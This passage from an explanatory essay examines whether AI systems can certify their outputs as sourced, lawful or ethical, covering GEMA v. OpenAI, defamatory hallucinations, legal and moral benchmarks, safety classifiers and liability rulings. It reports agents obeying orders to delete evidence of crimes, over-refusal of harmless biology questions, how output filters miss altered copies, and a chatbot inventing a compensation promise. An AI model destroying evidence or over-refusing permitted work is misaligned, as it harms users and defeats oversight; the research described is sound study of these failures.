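A program can easily test whether a link works, but a person or another model has to judge whether the page supports the sentence, and both make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. When the verifier is fallible, the theory's guarantee for each output no longer holds. Researchers can still measure how often citations are valid, as the benchmark HalluHard does by checking whether a cited source exists and supports the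 claim.

In 2026, The New York Times published a test by the AI start-up Oumi of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. About 91% of the answers were correct, but for 56% of those correct answers, the linked pages did not fully support them. About 51% of all answers were therefore correct but not fully supported, and a user who checked the links could have confirmed only about 40%.

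A missing source is thus poor evidence that an answer is wrong. The value of a supporting source depends on how often the links also seem to support wrong answers. If they never did, every supported answer would be right. If they seemed to support half of the wrong answers, about 10% of the supported answers would be wrong. That is slightly more than the 9% among all answers, so checking the links would have achieved nothing.

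A model can make its claims easier to check by quoting the exact words it relies on, since a program can search the cited page for them. The search would catch an invented quotation, but not a quotation taken out of context or a mistake on the page.

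## Whether models can tell that an output is unlawful

Even when a good source shows that a statement is true, whether it is legal to publish depends on legal rules, which a model may know well, and on facts about the situation, most of which the text doesn't contain.

### One paragraph in several settings

Suppose a model writes this about an invented English roofer:

> In 2014 a court sent Martin Keel of Keel Roofing to prison for 18 months for fraud. He had taken deposits from elderly customers for repairs he never made.

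Whether this paragraph is lawful depends on who uses it, where, when and why:

| What changes | Probably lawful | Possibly unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Court records show the conviction | The court convicted a different Martin Keel |
| Date and motive | A local newspaper prints it in 2015 | A rival roofer posts it in 2026 to ruin him |
| Place | The rival posts it in the United States for American readers | The rival posts it in England |
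| Licence | The newspaper that owns the wording prints it | Another website copies the wording without permission |
| Use | A journalist puts it in a news report | A letting agency keeps it on file to screen tenants |

The dates matter because in England, under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction like Keel's becomes "spent" some years after the sentence ends. Anyone who maliciously publishes a spent conviction can lose the right to defend a libel claim by proving it is true. American law protects true reports of public court records much more strongly. The letting agency has a different problem, because British and EU data protection law restricts who may keep records of criminal convictions, with exemptions for journalism.

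Because the wording is the same in both columns, a check based only on the text must produce the same result for both, and it will be wrong about one of them. A well-informed model could answer that the paragraph is lawful if the conviction is real, the motive is honest and so on. That would be good advice, but someone would still have to establish the facts.

A European case about Google's chatbot Gemini raises the same difficulty. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued over Gemini's use of its articles. Gemini can fetch web pages while it composes an answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, thinks that this can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press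 rights in 2 ways*, picks out two. The answer may follow an article so closely that readers can skip the original, or the system may have got past a paywall to reach it. The facts in the article remain free for anyone to use. Comparing the answer with the article could expose close copying, but nothing in the answer would reveal that the system had bypassed a paywall. (Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court.)

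### Memorisation and GEMA v. OpenAI

A model can also reproduce a protected text from memory, without fetching anything. If the same song lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, it may learn to predict them almost from start to finish. Birthdays pose the opposite problem, because a model may see them too rarely to learn them.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data. LG München I's November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, describes how GEMA's lawyers showed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. They asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a song were or how its chorus went, and it answered with recognisable versions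 of the lyrics without searching the web.

In its own demonstration, OpenAI used thirteen leading tasks to get the chatbot to produce lines from two of the songs. One task asked for the usual German word for an electrical device with rotor blades that moves air. The Munich court was not persuaded that this explained GEMA's results, because GEMA's questions had not steered the chatbot towards particular words and the lyrics were too long and complex to be produced by chance. GEMA's lawyers had told some of the chatbots that they were experts who could reproduce any lyrics correctly, but that instruction contained no lyrics.

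The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, even though nobody could point to a file that held them. It compared them to music in an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though compression removes part of the sound. European law has an exception for text and data mining that lets developers copy protected works to analyse them. In the court's view, that exception covers copies made while assembling the training data but not copies that end up in the model. If developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

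The answers also infringed copyright, and OpenAI was responsible for them because such simple questions had produced them. The court left open the possibility that a user who provokes a copy with elaborate prompts would be responsible instead. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI also had to disclose its related revenue and compensate GEMA. The court rejected only the claim that attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated the authors' personality rights (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

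Two parts of this ruling are a problem for self-certification. The model reproduced several of the lyrics with mistakes, so an answer can be inaccurate and still infringe copyright. And because the copy of the lyrics in the model is itself an infringement, the company running the model would still be breaking the law even if the model reviewed each of its answers perfectly. Location also matters, since the order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

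The ruling is not final, because OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that GEMA had also largely won in the lower court against Suno, an AI music company. The case involved six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development but denies copying directly. That ruling isn't final either.

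### No record of the training data

Training gives a model no list of its sources, so it cannot look them up even to warn that a passage might be a copy. A reply such as "this song was not in my training data" is therefore only a prediction.

The provider has the data but may struggle to search them. OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators that connecting information in its datasets to a particular person can be extremely difficult because the data are unstructured. Outsiders have even less information about what a model was trained on. The publisher Like Company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, but the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found nothing to support this and advised the court not to answer the questions about training.

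Measures of a model's probabilities can partly substitute for a record. LG München I notes that researchers can combine several of them to judge whether a model has memorised a text, even without access to the training data. One such measure, perplexity, is low when the model assigns a text high probability. A long, original passage with very low perplexity probably appeared many times in training. Because these measures use the model's probabilities, they can work even if the model's own account is wrong. They don't show whether the copy is legal, though, because the model may have memorised a text that anyone may print, such as the American Declaration of Independence, or a novel that the provider has licensed.

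OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that its models, including GPT-4, don't contain or store copies of the information they learned from. The Munich court found that GPT-4 did contain the lyrics. The disagreement is partly about what "contain" means. The model has no file of lyrics inside it, but it outputs them in response to a short question, and the court considered that enough to count as containing them.

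### Filters and substantial similarity

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, a law firm's commentary, lists filters among the measures that providers may need to comply with the ruling. A simple filter works like this:

1. The provider collects the texts it wants to protect.
2. A program splits them into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores every run in an index.
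3. When the model writes an answer, the program splits it in the same way and looks up each run.
4. If enough runs match, the program blocks the answer or asks the model for another.

This separate check doesn't rely on the model's judgment and is very good at catching exact copies, but it is easy to evade, even by accident. A twenty-word passage contains thirteen eight-word runs. If the model gets only the eighth and sixteenth words wrong, no run matches and the passage gets through. The lyrics in the GEMA case were altered, so such a filter could easily miss them.

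Shorter runs would catch more altered copies but raise more false alarms. An index of three-word runs would contain "once upon a", so the filter would flag any new fairy tale that used the phrase. The filter also misses copies of texts that are not in the index, and flags copies of indexed texts even when the user has a licence.

Counting matching words can't settle whether an output infringes copyright. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in their protected expression, leaving out facts, ideas and stock phrases. In the Infopaq case of 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A much longer list of train times may have no protection. Two accounts of the same football match can share a great deal of wording because they share the facts, while a novel retold in new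 words can take so much of the plot and characters that it infringes. A score based on shared wording would wrongly rate the match reports as more likely to infringe than the retold novel.

Models that compare meaning could do better on the retold novel. They would still have to decide how much of a plot is protected, which judges disagree about, and whether an exception for quotation or parody applies. A score could sensibly be used to refer doubtful cases to a lawyer, but no fixed threshold would match the legal test.

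### Statements about people

When a user complains that an answer is defamatory or breaches data protection law, the complaint may depend on claims that the model made up. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose someone then asks the same model whether it would be lawful to publish that answer. The model could reason correctly that newspapers may generally report criminal convictions, and approve the answer because it reports one. The legal reasoning would be right, but the conviction would still be fictitious. Better knowledge of defamation law wouldn't help, because truth is usually the main defence and the model would be relying on its own invention to establish it.

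OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that ChatGPT had gained online search since the version in the complaint. Search might help, but finding nothing online is weak evidence that a crime is invented, because web pages rarely state that a person did not commit one. A complete register of convictions would be a much better source, as the court's own records were for Varghese, but such registers are usually closed to the public.

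Holmen complained to the Norwegian data protection authority with the help of noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. The complaint (noyb, 2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. In it, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing the complaint.

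An earlier complaint concerned only a wrong date of birth. Fortune (2024) reports that it came from Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and was told that this was impossible. The Austrian authority received the complaint in April 2024 and decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint was with the Irish regulator's complaints unit from January 2025. It was still pending that December.

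The GDPR's accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, considering what the data are for, so not every false statement is illegal. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it did to prevent and correct the error, which the model cannot determine from the conversation.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on subjects such as maths and history. It had never assessed the general accuracy of what the models wrote about individuals, so there was no measured error rate for those statements. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators concluded that the company had failed to meet the accuracy requirements in their laws.

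OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that making a trained model forget specific information was not currently feasible. If OpenAI can't correct an error, it adds the person's details to a blocklist that keeps them out of future answers. This can stop a false story from appearing, but only after someone has noticed it, complained and proved that the details are theirs. The regulators pointed out that OpenAI can't always verify this, for example when a person has a common name. The blocklist also doesn't change the model itself, so the model would be no better at recognising the story as false.

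### Tests of legal knowledge

Early AI legal research tools made many mistakes about the law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools searched legal databases before answering, but 17% to 33% of their answers were still hallucinations, meaning they were false or cited a source that didn't support them. The best tool gave accurate and complete answers to 65% of the questions.

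One of those questions was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had in fact joined the majority. One product accepted the premise and added more false information about the case. The models behind such tools have improved so much since 2024 that the error rates are mostly of historical interest. A false premise from the user is still dangerous in a legality check, because the user is often the only source for the facts.

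More recent tests have models apply privacy and AI law. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) tested ten models on exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which people take to qualify as specialists in privacy or AI governance. A good result would show that a model knows the rules, but exam questions supply the relevant facts, and finding those facts is much of a compliance officer's work.

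*AIReg-Bench* (2025) is closer to real compliance work. It compares models' and legal experts' assessments of whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. The first evaluation covered ten leading models. The benchmark tests judgment as well as memory, but the assessments depend entirely on the description of the system. If a company falsely wrote that it had tested its product for bias, a model could agree with the experts and both would be wrong.

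Other violations are harder to spot because nothing in the wording looks suspicious. *EADC* (2026) tests whether models can find these, using a benchmark built with experts in AI compliance. The benchmark's creators argue that earlier ones relied on general standards of risk that don't match actual laws. Five leading models, including GPT-5.5, had to find risks that were only implied, that followed from combining several statements or that depended on the scenario. The main measure is the detection rate, the share of risks that a model finds. Like the detection rates in Li's tests of self-correction, it doesn't count false alarms.

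For a legality check, accuracy can be even more misleading than the detection rate, because most outputs are lawful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are unlawful. These two checks are invented:

| Check | Verdicts that are correct | Unlawful outputs approved | Lawful outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99% | 100 | 0 |
| Catches 90% of unlawful outputs and rejects 5% of lawful ones | 95% | 10 | 495 |

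The useless check is more accurate, but the better one prevents 90 of the 100 violations. However, fewer than one in six of the outputs it rejects are unlawful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm violations and wrongful rejections do. A bank might gladly have lawyers review 585 rejected letters to stop 90 illegal ones, while a newspaper that had to drop 495 lawful stories would probably switch the check off.

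### Agents with illegal instructions

An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf can break the law without publishing anything. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of employees and leaves them to run the company. The agents' actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever legal status the agents have.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to obey the law even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employer and indifferent to the law. Conscience or fear of prison may lead a human employee to refuse to shred evidence, which makes large crimes harder to organise. An obedient agent would remove that obstacle. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without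 making them legal persons with rights.

To follow the law, an agent needs to recognise an illegal order and refuse it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime while an employee was in danger. Each model faced the situation ten times, and the researchers sorted its responses into four groups: explicitly illegal, implicitly illegal, neutral (the model did not obey but did nothing to help) and ideal (the model tried to warn other employees or contact the police).

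The behavior of GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was explicitly illegal in nine runs and implicitly illegal in the tenth. In two of its runs, Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but not of the violent crime, which suggests that it distinguished between the two. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate. A model that obeyed 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of obeying in all ten runs. The crimes were also blatant, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would notice something subtler, such as a missing consent form.

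The cases in which the model openly chose to follow the illegal instruction matter most for self-certification, because the failure there seems to lie less in the model's knowledge of the law than in how it used that knowledge. Such a model might pass an exam on the destruction of evidence and still destroy evidence when instructed to.

The response labelled "ideal" is debatable. An agent that contacts the police about a real attack could save a life. But a model that can invent a murder conviction for Holmen could also report an innocent person. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that stops work and alerts a human. Refusing to delete a file is a safer default because someone can still delete it later if the suspicion is mistaken.

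### Narrow rules and supplied facts

Unlawful outputs are much easier to detect when the rule is precise and the facts come from a reliable record. For example, EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. If a parcel arrived on 3 March, the customer had until 17 March to cancel, so a cancellation on 15 March was in time. A shop's chatbot would be wrong to refuse it, and a simple program with the two dates could catch the mistake before the customer saw the reply.

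The model can help by finding the rule and setting out its conditions. The program then does the arithmetic using dates from the order system, so nobody has to rely on the model for either. Someone must still translate the law into the program correctly. For instance, the right to withdraw doesn't cover goods made to the customer's specifications, and a program without that exception would wrongly approve refunds for engraved rings. This is another example of the specification gap, but a lawyer can review a short list of conditions once, and the program can then apply it to thousands of orders.

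A certificate from such a system could make a modest claim, such as "This refusal breaches the 14-day rule if the parcel arrived on 3 March and the goods were not made to order." Anyone with the order record could check it. The same approach would work for a publisher that keeps a database of its licences and wants to know whether it may reprint a photograph in Germany next year. It would not work for the roofer's rival, because no database records the rival's motive.

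## Whether models can judge the ethics of an output

A request to confirm that an output is ethical doesn't specify what to check, unlike a rule such as the 14-day limit on cancelling a purchase. "Ethical" can mean that the output complies with a written policy, that most people would approve of it, or that it is right.

### Policy, agreement and rightness

An output can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the airline's letter urging an injured passenger to settle could comply with a code that requires only truth and politeness, even if most people thought the letter unfair.

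A policy can also block an output that is ethical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5, it knowingly blocked some biology questions that were very likely harmless, to leave a margin for safety. The system sent those questions to a less capable model. The policy could therefore stop Fable 5 from explaining a patient's lab results, although hardly anyone would call that explanation unethical.

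Public approval doesn't guarantee that an output is ethical either. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. Most of the public would have agreed with a letter advising an engaged couple to separate because one was Black and the other white, but the letter would still have been wrong.

A checker can compare an output with a policy if it has the policy's text, and a survey can measure how far people agree about the output. But people who ask whether an output is ethical usually want to know whether it is right, and nobody has a comparable record to check that against.

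### Training a model on written principles

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a constitution, a list of written principles, and had it correct its own answers:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke something harmful.
2. It critiques the answer against one of the principles.
3. It revises the answer in light of the critique.
4. After several rounds, the developers train the model on the revised answers.

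In a second stage, a model chooses the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices supply the reward for further training. All of this happens before release, so a user gets an answer from a model trained to follow the constitution but does not get a critique of that answer.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document to create training examples and rank responses. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Compliance with these limits is much easier to certify than compliance with the principles, because two careful readers will usually agree on whether an answer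 helps someone make a weapon but may well disagree on whether it showed good judgement.

In deliberative alignment, a 2024 method from OpenAI, developers give a model the text of a safety policy and have it reason about which parts apply to a request before it answers. A second model, which also has the text, grades the results. The developers then train on the best examples with the policy removed, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself. When a user later asks a question, the model can cite a rule from memory in its private reasoning and apply it, but the method does not check each time whether the model recalled the rule correctly.

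### Classifiers that screen outputs

A classifier is a separate model that checks a request, an answer or both against a policy. This is closer to an inspection, but it is still a first-party check when the provider runs the classifier, as is usually the case.

Anthropic's classifiers have their own constitutions, which list what to block and what to allow. In August 2026, to reduce false alarms on biology questions, Anthropic rewrote these rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches dangerous content but gives no false-pass rate. A classifier that approved more of everything would also raise fewer false alarms, so the 85% drop alone doesn't show that this one got better at telling harmful questions from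 harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage arrangement that uses less compute. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a more accurate one checks only those that the first one flags. The first classifier's false alarms do little damage because the second can overrule them, but an exchange that the first wrongly passes is not checked again.

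The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is now very low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the new one refuses 0.05%. These figures include justified refusals, so the false-alarm rates must be even lower. But some users can be refused far more often than the average. When Fable 5 came out with much broader safeguards, it fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general test by Artificial Analysis, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

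False-pass rates are harder to find. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives one. It studied conversations in which a chatbot might undermine a user's own judgement and, to save money, used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose which conversations the larger Claude Opus 4.5 should examine. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 12% of those that the larger one rated as moderate or severe, and a second stage can't catch what the first has discarded. The larger model's ratings may also be wrong, and this was a research tool rather than a product safeguard, so the rate for classifiers in daily use could be quite different.

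It is also easy to mistake a refusal for a finding. In *BioFirewall*, a 2026 study of biosecurity screening, Claude models received biological sequences, some of them for toxins. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives these refusal rates:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Haiku refused none of the toxins. The only sequence it rejected was harmless, and it did so for containing invalid codes. Sonnet refused slightly more toxins than Opus but more than five times as many harmless sequences, which suggests that many of its refusals were a reaction to the subject rather than to a danger it had detected.

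### Tests of moral judgement

Policies cover only what their writers thought of, so researchers also test whether models can reason about cases with no rule to follow. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. A language model judged which criteria each model's reasoning met. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those for explaining how competing considerations weigh against each other. The judging model received the full reasoning of some models and only summaries for others, so comparisons between companies are not very reliable.

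To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts argue for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. This is a good property in a test of reasoning, but it means that a model could score well while recommending either course of action, so a high score doesn't show whether the recommendation is right.

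*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested verdicts instead. On short everyday cases labelled either acceptable or unacceptable, four models from 2025 matched the expected label 92–96% of the time in their best set-ups. They matched it only 59–66% of the time on longer dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. Part of the drop comes from having five possible labels instead of two. GPT-4.1's confidence also became much less reliable, with its calibration error rising from 0.03 on the short cases to 0.33 on the Reddit dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error stayed at about 0.1.

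A model can also rank actions much as people do and still misjudge them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people, who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions higher than people did, and bad actions lower. They would be some help in ranking outputs, but a pass mark on their scale would not match the same mark on the human scale.

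### Model advice and The Ethicist

The results look more impressive when people rate the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice on 20 ethical dilemmas with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in his New York Times column, The Ethicist. Participants were not told who had written which, and they found the two about equally useful, with no significant difference between the ratings. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. This preference came mainly from laypeople, who chose GPT-4's advice 60% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 56% of the time and business students 51%, and neither figure clearly differs from an even split.

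The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a larger comparison in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's.

People may rate models' moral judgments highly partly because they are well written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the style of the answers and notes that the human ones came from undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the effect of style by showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, but their participants judged whether the advice was useful, which does not show that it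 was right.

Meincke and colleagues also found that the source of advice affects people's preferences. Before seeing any advice, 73% of participants preferred to hear from a human expert. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53% preferred Appiah's when the sources were shown, compared with 46% when they were not.

### When rewording changes the verdict

Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2026 paper in Nature on testing moral competence, distinguishes giving acceptable answers from giving them for relevant reasons. In an example from UAB Reporter (2026), lying to a spouse may be fine if it's part of a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge should respond to details like the party and ignore details like the day.

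van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They altered the stories while keeping the conflict the same, and separately altered the way they asked for a verdict:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
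| One added remark, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Open-ended advice instead of a choice of labels | 55.0% |

The models changed 4–13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so the trivial edits made little or no difference. The other edits could have a large effect. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

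The models' explicit judgements were harsher than their open-ended advice. When they had to choose a label, they blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases. Given the same stories with no instructions, they did so in only 9% and mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions. The size of the gap is approximate, because another model labelled the free replies, and two people who tried the same task agreed on the exact label only 66% of the time. Still, someone who receives a supportive reply could probably get a much harsher one by asking for a verdict.

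Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19% of their verdicts when only the form of the request changed. The instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 9% of the time, compared with 54% for verdicts that no one was at fault. Models also tended to waver on the same dilemmas when asked repeatedly, so a system could use repeated answers to identify cases that need a person to judge them.

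Newer models seem better at ignoring distractions. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chats to the cases and compared the new lists with the originals by meaning. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had found several earlier models significantly worse than ordinary people at separating relevant facts from irrelevant detail.

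The earlier study, though, compared the quality of models' answers with people's, while the later one checked only whether a model's answers stayed the same. A model that overlooked the same important fact every time would look perfectly stable. The later study also tested lists of features, not verdicts, so it doesn't show that models' verdicts have become steadier.

### Moral self-correction

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) provided the first strong evidence that models can correct themselves on moral matters. In one test question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked their largest model to avoid stereotypes and to think first about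 how to do so, its bias score fell by 84%.

The term "self-correction" overstates what the model did. The request to avoid stereotypes came with the question, so the model was following an instruction rather than reviewing a finished answer. The result shows that a model can write less biased answers on request, but not that it can tell which of its answers are biased.

In another experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, a model decided whether to admit students to a law school class. With no instruction about race, it favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and room to reason before answering, it favoured Black students by 7 points. Ganguli and colleagues call this over-correction, but add that it may be desirable where a decision is meant to make up for past injustice and the law allows it. Whether the result is fair therefore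 depends on the standard used, and a model's statement that its decisions were fair would not show which standard it had applied.

Later researchers were more sceptical. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) calls the effect superficial because the text improved without a matching change in the model's internal activity. It also cites toxic phrases that models failed to detect and revisions that worked by adding text. A superficial improvement can still be useful, since readers see only the text, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because a considerate closing sentence can make an answer look repaired while the harmful part remains.

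Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* that models could recognise that an output was immoral but struggled to identify what made it so. The same problem appeared in the maths tests. Attempts to improve recognition and correction together produced inconsistent results.

Self-correction also did badly when Thomas and colleagues compared ten ways of prompting a model. They combined the accuracy results into a relative score, from 0 for the worst performance in the study to 1 for the best. Self-correction scored 0.14, the second-lowest result, while showing the model a few worked examples scored 0.97 with about a fifth as much text. One test case changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee", and the self-correcting model got the harmless version wrong. The researchers tried only one self-correction prompt, on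 fewer cases than the simpler methods, so a better procedure might score much higher.

Moral questions about images gave a similar result. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were highly accurate at first but corrected almost none of their errors. InternVL3.5-38B corrected many errors but also changed many correct answers to wrong ones. These models are all older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at revising their moral judgements.

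### The dispute over moral certificates

Some researchers think that models are already good enough to rely on. Danica Dillion and colleagues, who ran the 900-person comparison, wrote that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as quoted in Scientific American. There is also a practical case for using models' verdicts. Most outputs are not dilemmas, models agree with people on more than nine in ten clear cases, and their verdicts are fairly steady when one side is plainly at fault. A provider could let a model judge the clear cases and send the rest to a person.

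Critics object that a model's ethical verdict rests on no agreed standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this with MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its trainer would advise. A model that learns from a company's constitution is in much the same position. Its approval of an answer means roughly that the company would approve, and no one can hold the model accountable if that verdict is wrong.

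Defenders can reply that this asks too much, since Appiah cannot prove that his advice is right either. Ethicists often disagree, yet newspapers print their advice and hospitals consult them. Most of what a chatbot writes would go unreviewed if a model didn't review it.

But a hospital ethicist is a named person who can lose their job, and colleagues can demand reasons and hold the ethicist to them. People also have the least need for a certificate in clear cases, since few need to ask whether it is wrong to put shampoo in someone's coffee. They want reassurance about hard cases, where a model's verdict can depend on who describes the situation. The defenders are right that models make useful filters, but the critics have the better argument about certification.

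A company could still certify compliance with its own code. The certificate would be more useful if it included the code's version and how often the company's classifier had missed violations in testing. The code would have to be readable. Shany makes this point about Anthropic in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, arguing that if the company thinks its constitution is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version better suited to them. With a readable code, the injured passenger could see that the airline requires truth and politeness but has no rule about a fair price.

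## How courts assign responsibility for false outputs

Most false outputs carry no company certification, so courts must decide whose statement each one is and whether anyone must pay damages or stop repeating it. Courts in China, Canada, Germany and the United States have ruled differently, partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies.

### The Hangzhou case

Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that in June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got a description of a campus that did not exist. The chatbot kept giving the same information when Liang objected. After Liang supplied evidence, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there but sought only 9,999 yuan.

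The promise seemed to supply what ChatGPT's "yes" in Mata had lacked, a party who would pay if the claim was false. The court held that there was no such party. It dismissed the case in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. (Some summaries date the ruling to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December that it had taken legal effect.)

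Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a binding declaration, so the chatbot could not make one itself. It had not made one for the company either, because it was not the company's agent or messenger and nothing showed that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that Liang could not reasonably treat text from a system known to be unpredictable as the company's commitment.

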